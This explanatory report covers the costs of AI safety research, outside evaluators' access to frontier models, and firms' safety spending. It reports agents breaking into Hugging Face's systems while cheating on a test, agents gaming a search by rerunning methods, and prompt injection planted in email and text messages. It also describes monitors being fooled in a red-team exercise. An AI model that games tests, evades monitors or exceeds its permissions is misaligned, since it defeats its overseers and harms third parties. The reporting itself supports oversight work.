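Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and on each one the model reads a million tokens and writes 20,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, so the test would cost $1,650. With Google's much smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40, it would cost about $11.

### Testing a finished model

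The most expensive models to test are agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own. Testing one means paying for the files it reads, the commands it runs and the mistakes it corrects. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks, according to Hugging Face. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average, but the leaderboard covered nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass through a single benchmark, GAIA, cost from $7.80 to $2,829. Spending more did not reliably produce a better score. One agent scored 28.5 per cent for $2,828, while another scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686.

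An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a careful tester repeats the test. On one benchmark, scores fell from 60 per cent on a single attempt to 25 per cent when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost to about $320,000.

Safety researchers already compromise on their experiments because of cost. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with hazards added, including instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Agents lost 3.6 per cent of the passes they had achieved on matching tasks without the hazard when the instructions were in the body of an email, and 24.3 per cent when they were in a text message. The researchers could afford to run three of the models only once, so they excluded them from any analysis that needed repeated attempts.

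Shortening a test saves less for agents than for simple question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of the simple benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) tries another approach, predicting the outcome of an attempt before the agent finishes. It reports that running the most expensive of three frontier models once through a set of programming tasks costs more than $2,200.

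Some of the expense is for things other than chips. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

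### What a spending limit hides

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The test shows how much the budget can affect the result. It measures capability rather than safety, but the budget can also affect the result when a safety tester checks whether a model can do something dangerous.

In the official run, each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two problems and the others solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

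Going by the published costs, the 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,400 together, so nearly all the money was spent on attempts that failed. Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, the cheapest $363, so the official limit would have stopped each of those attempts before it finished. A model's failure within a fixed budget is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task, and the tester has to pay for many failures to get stronger evidence.

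AI companies may also have spent far more than outside testers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, and many of these came from OpenAI's single release of more than 700 proofs. In its September announcement, Epoch AI complained that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results.

### Why testing the newest models costs more each year

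*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks of science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Over the same period, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

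The price of running a model can fall while the cost of a record score rises, because the best models use many more tokens. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

If these rates continued, a test that costs $1,000 on today's best model would cost between $9,000 and $324,000 on the best model two years from now. Matching today's score would by then cost between $10 and $40. The width of the first range shows how uncertain the trend is. Each benchmark's sample contains only five to seven record-setting models, and the software data are too thin to rule out no fall in price at all. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also says that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. It was a reply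 to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that AI progress creates a lasting burden of running costs.

Whether the trend hurts safety research depends on the research question. A team studying why models flatter their users can use a cheap model that is as good as last year's best, but deciding whether a new model is safe to release requires testing that model and paying its price.

### Examining a model's internal workings

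Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers need its weights, so they usually work on open-weight models and pay only for chips.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports its compute cost unusually precisely. A transcoder is a small network that imitates one part of a model but uses few of its own components at a time, which makes it easier to interpret. The study tested whether the patterns transcoders find are new, and concluded that many just reproduce the model's own neurons. One training run took about three hours on one H200, and the listed training and evaluation work adds up to between 900 and 1,000 H200-hours. That is about $2,500 at the H100 price of $2.50 an hour, although an H200 usually rents for somewhat more. The total also excludes tens of thousands of judgments that the researchers bought from a Claude model.

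The compute needed grows quickly when researchers want to examine every part of a larger model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools for examining all the layers of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, up to one with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). Some of the tools follow a pattern across several layers. In the simplest design, the computation for these grows with the square of the number of layers, so covering ten times as many layers takes a hundred times the computation. A more efficient design reduced this to roughly ten times. Even so, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce the set (Google DeepMind, 2025). The earlier, smaller set took about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it was built to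 explain (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Google released the finished tools for free, so a university can now use them to study Gemma 3 without paying to train them. Countries that joined LOFT similarly did not have to pay for the reactor's construction, though they did pay a fee.

### Retraining a model to remove a fault

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by training it a little further, either to create a fault they want to study or to remove one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on 1,601 attempts to remove faults. The attempts covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document, and mainly used open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. AI agents proposed the methods and ran the experiments.

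Each method had about half an hour of training on one H200 GPU. For all 1,601 methods, that comes to roughly 800 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at $2.50 an hour, excluding the cost of testing the results. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but they may have harmed other abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to detect drops of that size.

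The cost was low partly because the ten faults chosen for the study already had tests that a computer could score in minutes. The study's second version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably.

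### Training a model from scratch

Some questions concern what a model learns in its original training, so researchers have to train new models to answer them rather than retrain a finished one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines how to release an open-weight model without helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually undo this in a few hundred training steps. The researchers instead removed text on dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered text and one on the original.

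The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does not protect against a user who can find that information with a search engine.

A common rule of thumb gives an estimate of what it cost to train one of these models:

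operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training one model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, one run takes roughly 16,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 80 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run costs about $40,000, and the study needed several. Filtering the data took much less compute, a day and a half on 80 chips.

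The budget still limited the study. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in a public test of the relevant biology, without trying to match the best models of the same size. They used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size to test whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. Training on extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 per cent to 9 per cent, and part of the effect survived later training. Testing whether the effect would be as large in a frontier model would cost much more.

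### What a frontier training run costs

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, without giving a source. The largest models may well cost more. Training a model with a hundred times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, on a hundred times as much text, would take 10,000 times as many operations. At the same efficiency and rental price, it would cost about $400 million.

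Outsiders cannot replace this guess with a measurement because the developers of the leading closed models seldom publish the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the chip-hours used. A developer that owns its chips may pay less per hour than a renter, but the price of the final run excludes salaries and earlier failed or preliminary runs.

Even the lower figures put frontier training in a different class from the published safety studies.

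| Experiment | Approximate cost | Number that $100 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*: examining internal workings | $2,500 | 40,000 |
| Chen and colleagues: retraining to remove ten faults | $11,500, including the AI agents | 8,700 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard: testing finished models | $40,000 | 2,500 |
| O'Brien and colleagues: training one model from scratch | $40,000, estimated from its size | 2,500 |

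### Why chips are easier to divide than a reactor

In the formula for a test reactor, the cost per experiment was F/n + v, and the fixed cost F made up most of the cost when the number of experiments n was small. Someone who rents chips pays almost no fixed cost, so the first experiment costs about the same as the tenth. A group that runs only one experiment a year pays just for that experiment.

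A data centre has very large fixed costs, but its owner spreads them over many customers, most of whom do no safety research. When a safety project ends, another customer can use the same chips to train a translation system, for example. LOFT had no comparable second use, so the people who wanted accident tests had to cover the whole cost of keeping it open. Sharing can still get a safety group a bulk discount or an engineer it could not hire alone, and public programmes lend compute to some researchers, but these are savings on something the group could buy in smaller amounts by itself.

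A group can also save money by using fewer chips for longer. The 16,000 chip-hours behind one *Deep Ignorance* model would take about twelve weeks on eight chips instead of about eight days on 80. This is impractical at the frontier, because the hypothetical $400 million run needs about 160 million chip-hours, which would take 80 chips almost 230 years.

Experiments that need a whole frontier training run are therefore the exception. To learn whether filtered data protects a frontier model as well as a small one, a researcher would ideally train two frontier models that differ only in their data. Testing only small models may lead to the wrong answer, just as the one-fifth-scale experiments on emergency cooling wrongly suggested that no water would get past the steam. Half a training run doesn't answer the question either, because it produces a weaker model.

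A firm that is about to train a frontier model anyway can filter the data for little extra money, since filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation in *Deep Ignorance*. To measure the effect, however, it must either pay for a second run without filtering or accept a comparison with an older model. Filtering could also make the model a worse product.

Researchers can avoid the expense of training a model from scratch when a change late in training is enough. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had an Anthropic model correct a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. The weaker model tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers still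 needed a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic does not release.

### When AI agents do the research

The studies above look cheap partly because the figures leave out salaries. If AI agents take over some of the work, compute will make up more of the cost.

Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and gave them up to eight hours to develop a method, so one human idea cost up to $1,200. For each fault, they also ran five agents for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in charges for the underlying model. The agents cost at most $960 and produced roughly 150 methods. Chips for training those methods cost about $190 more. A whole automated search therefore cost about as much as one human idea, excluding the chips used for testing and the other models that supervised the search.

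The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which humans had proposed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results and the humans could not. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The agents also needed supervision. A monitor found that they cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

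An earlier study suggests that the $4 figure understates the full cost. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that 800 hours of agent research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training as well as tokens. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, while two people working for seven days recovered 23 per cent.

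At $22 an hour, an agent still costs about a seventh as much as one of the human researchers. But agents run many more experiments, so a laboratory that replaces a researcher with agents may spend less in total but far more on compute. If each of the 150 methods needed three days on eight chips instead of half an hour on one, training them would cost about $216,000 instead of $190. For problems like that, the number of chips would limit how many ideas a laboratory could try.

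### Do academics and institutes lack compute?

Hugging Face argues that money, more than technical ability, now limits academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists when they try to test frontier agents. A three-run comparison of six models on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, made a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about small academic groups and add that the work is moving to private companies, which publish only some of what they learn.

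Wen, Qiu and colleagues take the opposite view in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment and that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers". The low cost of the interpretability and retraining studies fits this view, because when a study needs $2,500 of chips, the scarce input is someone who knows how to use them.

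Neither view rests on a survey of safety researchers, and each reflects where its supporters work. Wen and colleagues did part of their research through a programme at Anthropic, which trains frontier models and so is probably among the organisations least likely to run short of chips. The Hugging Face article promotes a project for sharing evaluation results, which is more attractive if evaluations are expensive. It also treats safety institutes as a single group, although it notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has run tests with millions of agent steps. The same institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, which involved training several models from scratch.

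The two views are compatible if they describe different experiments. A university group can afford to examine or retrain a small model, but it will struggle to test every new frontier agent several times, because the cost of testing is rising and each test is soon out of date. Part of that cost is duplicated, since firms, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks. Publishing full records of each run would let the next group spend its money on something new.

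More money would not remove every limit. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to an unreleased model, with capped usage, and sometimes get days to work instead of the weeks they used to get. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, said the short deadlines, the caps and even the expense of the tests arise because companies give outsiders access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

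## Access to frontier models

The developer of a closed model decides who may study it and how closely. Anyone can pay by the token to use the released version. Researchers who want access to an unreleased model or its training records need the developer's permission, even if they can afford the compute.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was an early description of this problem. Developers had restricted access to most of their newest models, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse, and outsiders risked having too little access for important safety research. The paper distinguished between sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it (training it a little further), inspecting its internal workings and modifying it, all of which a researcher might want to do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*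 (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the answers. With deeper access, they can mount stronger attacks on the model, study its internal workings and fine-tune it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the terms specialists now use. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture (the model's design) and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents and versions with fewer safeguards.

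### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the researcher can do | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Send inputs and read outputs | Measure how the released product behaves and look for ways past its safeguards |
| Safeguards off | Use a version that rarely refuses | Find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Retraining through an interface | Train the model on chosen examples without receiving the weights | Test whether a little training removes safe behaviour or brings out a hidden ability |
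| Full reasoning text and internal activity | Read the model's unedited reasoning and its activations | Look for deception, or for signs that the model knows it is in a test |
| Training checkpoints | Use copies that the developer saved during training | Find out when a fault appeared and which training caused it |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model | Do any experiment on the finished model without asking the developer |

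A researcher may have one kind of access to a model without having others. A developer can show its model's full reasoning text while keeping the weights and activations secret. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can do almost anything with the finished model, but may have no checkpoints from its training and know little about its training data.

There is a reasonable case for relying on prompts alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its advantages. An auditor can repeat a query as often as needed, use the same test on models with different designs, and observe the system as it would behave in practice. The risks are also lower than with deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

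One view is that auditors need more access when a model could cause harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have used the model internally for a long time. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn by prompting them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

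Apollo Research's work with OpenAI gives a more concrete reason to want checkpoints. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that this work found models can increasingly put their grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good results, progresses. A researcher with only the finished model could find this fault but could not watch it develop.

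White-box access to closed models has been much rarer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that white-box access had been most useful on open-weight models, where it helped researchers find harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). No external evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. The paper includes such access only in the highest of its three levels and says evaluators would probably need more than 20 working days to use it. It describes the middle level as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

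### What it costs to let in one more researcher

Once a developer has trained a model, another researcher adds little to the bill. The extra compute for a test is usually trivial beside the cost of training, and the developer already runs the model for its own staff or customers. It must also find a secure workspace and employees who can answer questions. The largest cost may be the risk of a leak:

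cost of one more evaluator = v + s + p × L

Here v is the cost of compute, s the cost of staff time and workspace, p the probability that the evaluator leaks something valuable, and L the loss if that happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that v is $50,000, s is $500,000, p is 1 per cent and L is $1 billion. The expected loss from a leak is then $10 million, about 95 per cent of the total cost. An evaluator who paid for all the compute, staff time and workspace would save the developer $550,000, while one who halved the chance of a leak would save it $5 million.

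This helps explain why evaluators put effort into security. METR (2026), the nonprofit that has done much of the outside testing, sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and limits who knows what. A developer can lower p further by requiring evaluators to work in its offices and on its equipment.

Nobody outside the company can check its estimate of L, and the company has reasons to make it large. The loss can include harm to everyone, such as a leak that helps criminals misuse the model, and harm to the company alone, such as a rival copying a training method. A company may also dislike an evaluation because it expects an embarrassing result, but finding such results is one of the purposes of independent testing.

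LOFT's owner wanted partners' money to keep the reactor open and already shared its results widely. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps its best models running because it uses or sells them, so a safety institute's fee would not affect that decision. The institute might also learn something that a rival would pay for.

The developer often pays the costs that a LOFT partner would have shared. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit, will take no payment from OpenAI, but that OpenAI will cover its compute and provide devices and workspace. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations either. It is funded by donations but has received access and tokens from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

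Evaluators still need money for salaries. In a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for their work. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Independent funding could solve that problem, but evaluators would still need the companies' permission to get access.

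### Tests of unreleased models

Outsiders already had considerable access by early 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, and METR ran a pilot with four companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with the full reasoning text, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop.

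Some of the most useful evidence required hardly any compute. To judge whether monitors could catch an agent by reading its reasoning, METR needed to know whether the models could reason at length without writing it down. Information about the models' architecture showed that they could not, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An outsider would have had difficulty establishing either fact, even with a large budget for prompts.

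For another part of the assessment, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes, as they would read a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. Because the experiment tested the company's defences, it could not have been done with access to a model alone.

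METR says deep access let it limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The companies could redact or anonymise their own information but had no right to approve the joint report. METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company did so. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

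Permission can also end. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in July 2026 and later resumed them.

### Six days at OpenAI

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

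The visit was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI redacted nothing else that METR considered important to its conclusions, so lack of time probably limited the researchers more than secrecy did here.

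A fuller investigation would examine whether the agents had learned this behaviour in particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR told The Decoder that this could take weeks or months and would require deep access. Investigators could use the checkpoints to look for the point at which the behaviour began.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company and see some of what its staff see. OpenAI then promised to do the same, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators there would have "employee-like access".

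Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. White-box access normally includes the architecture, so even this arrangement falls short of it.

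Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. The middle tier offers more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

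Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need the same information that makes the model valuable, so neither side can simply agree to leave it out.

For a separate assessment, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic for about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had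 to leave out.

The access changed what the public learned. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

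Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for withholding details of a training method. But the redactions also protect the company's profits, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of it safety alone would justify withholding.

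### OpenAI's four pilots

The principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources available to them include checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

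| Assessor | What it will study | Access and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Selected models, checkpoints and training records; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
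| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults | A handful of models with full reasoning text; six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work brings outside specialists closer to white-box research on closed models than the January paper found. It looks less like an independent audit than the others, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI find and fix faults.

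The terms affect what the other three can find and report. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse their requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, including those on internal-only models. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

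Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought employees mattered because they can tell an outsider what the investigation has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

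Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Checkpoints and training records let outsiders investigate causes that they could not find through prompts. But with only six weeks and material that OpenAI selects, they have much less freedom than an employee to follow an unexpected lead.

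### Open-weight models as scaled rigs

Researchers without inside access to a company's models can study an open-weight model instead, much as reactor engineers used a small rig when they had no full-sized one. With an open-weight model, researchers can run white-box experiments without anyone's approval and publish everything. Others can then repeat the work on the same weights, which they cannot do with METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic.

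The list of METR's evaluation reports in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows this difference. Of the 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The three without any company involvement all covered Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Open-weight models are not far behind. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. For a safety researcher, though, the delay is longer:

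delay = internal use before release + open-weight lag + length of the study

If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an equally capable open-weight model follows four months after the release, and a study of that model takes another three months, the results arrive nine months after the company first had that level of capability. The delay may not matter for a lasting question, such as how models represent a concept, but it matters a great deal if the company needs to decide whether its new agents are safe to use this month.

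The gap also affects how fast outsiders can work, because they increasingly use AI to do research. *Model access for third-parties* warns that company employees may have access to much better models than external safety researchers do, and argues that both groups should have equal access. An open-weight model that is good enough to study may still be a weaker research assistant than the model a company's own safety team uses.

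Methods are probably more likely than measurements to carry over from open-weight to closed models. Chen and colleagues found ways of removing faults that also worked on somewhat larger open-weight models, but they ran a new search for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Their work therefore shows that a similar approach can succeed near the frontier, but not that a method found on a small model would have worked there unchanged.

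The argument for open-weight research is that models from different developers have much in common. Most are trained on large amounts of text and then on tasks, so a test for deception or a tool for reading activations may need only modest changes to work on another developer's model. Researchers can also use a failure in an open-weight model to decide what to look for in a closed one, even if they cannot use it to estimate how often they will find it.

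However, two models with similar test scores may have been trained very differently. Researchers cannot use an open-weight model to find out how often another company's model deceives its users, or whether that company's monitors would detect it. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents working together inside OpenAI's test environment. A researcher could build something similar with open-weight agents, but would not know whether the same training had caused the behaviour in both cases.

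Reactor engineers could use quantities such as the Froude number to predict which effects in a full-size reactor a small test rig would distort. AI researchers have no comparable formula for predicting one model's rate of deception from another's.

The full-scale German tests eventually showed which results from smaller rigs had been misleading. To make the same comparison for AI, someone has to take an experiment done on an open-weight model and repeat it on a frontier model, which often requires internal access that outsiders lack. Developers could repeat many published experiments at little cost and, without revealing how they trained the model, report whether each result held.

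## Safety research paid for inside AI firms

AI developers decide who may study their closed models, and they also pay for much of the safety research on those models. Nobody has published a reliable total for this spending. Some available figures count chips, while others count staff or grants, and the firms chose what to include in several of them.

### What the firms have disclosed

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. The share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. It also said that some safety research relies more on human expertise than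 on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The figures cover only one week, and Anthropic decided which work counted as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it expects its embedded evaluators to monitor such measures.

Anthropic has not disclosed what it spends on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus for its share sale did not include the figure. The public version, filed in October, shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of that went to research (an invented split) and safety's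 July share held throughout, safety compute would have cost about $270 million in those six months, before salaries.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the earlier share, so nobody can compare its total with Anthropic's 6 per cent. Some of the shifted resources may also go to monitoring, which is a running cost rather than research. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

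OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to say how many people they employ on safety, so a columnist asked the business intelligence company Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four firms, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The search probably missed some people, but it also included temporary fellows and outsiders who hunt for bugs. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff was much too low, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected, but none of the three provided its own figure.

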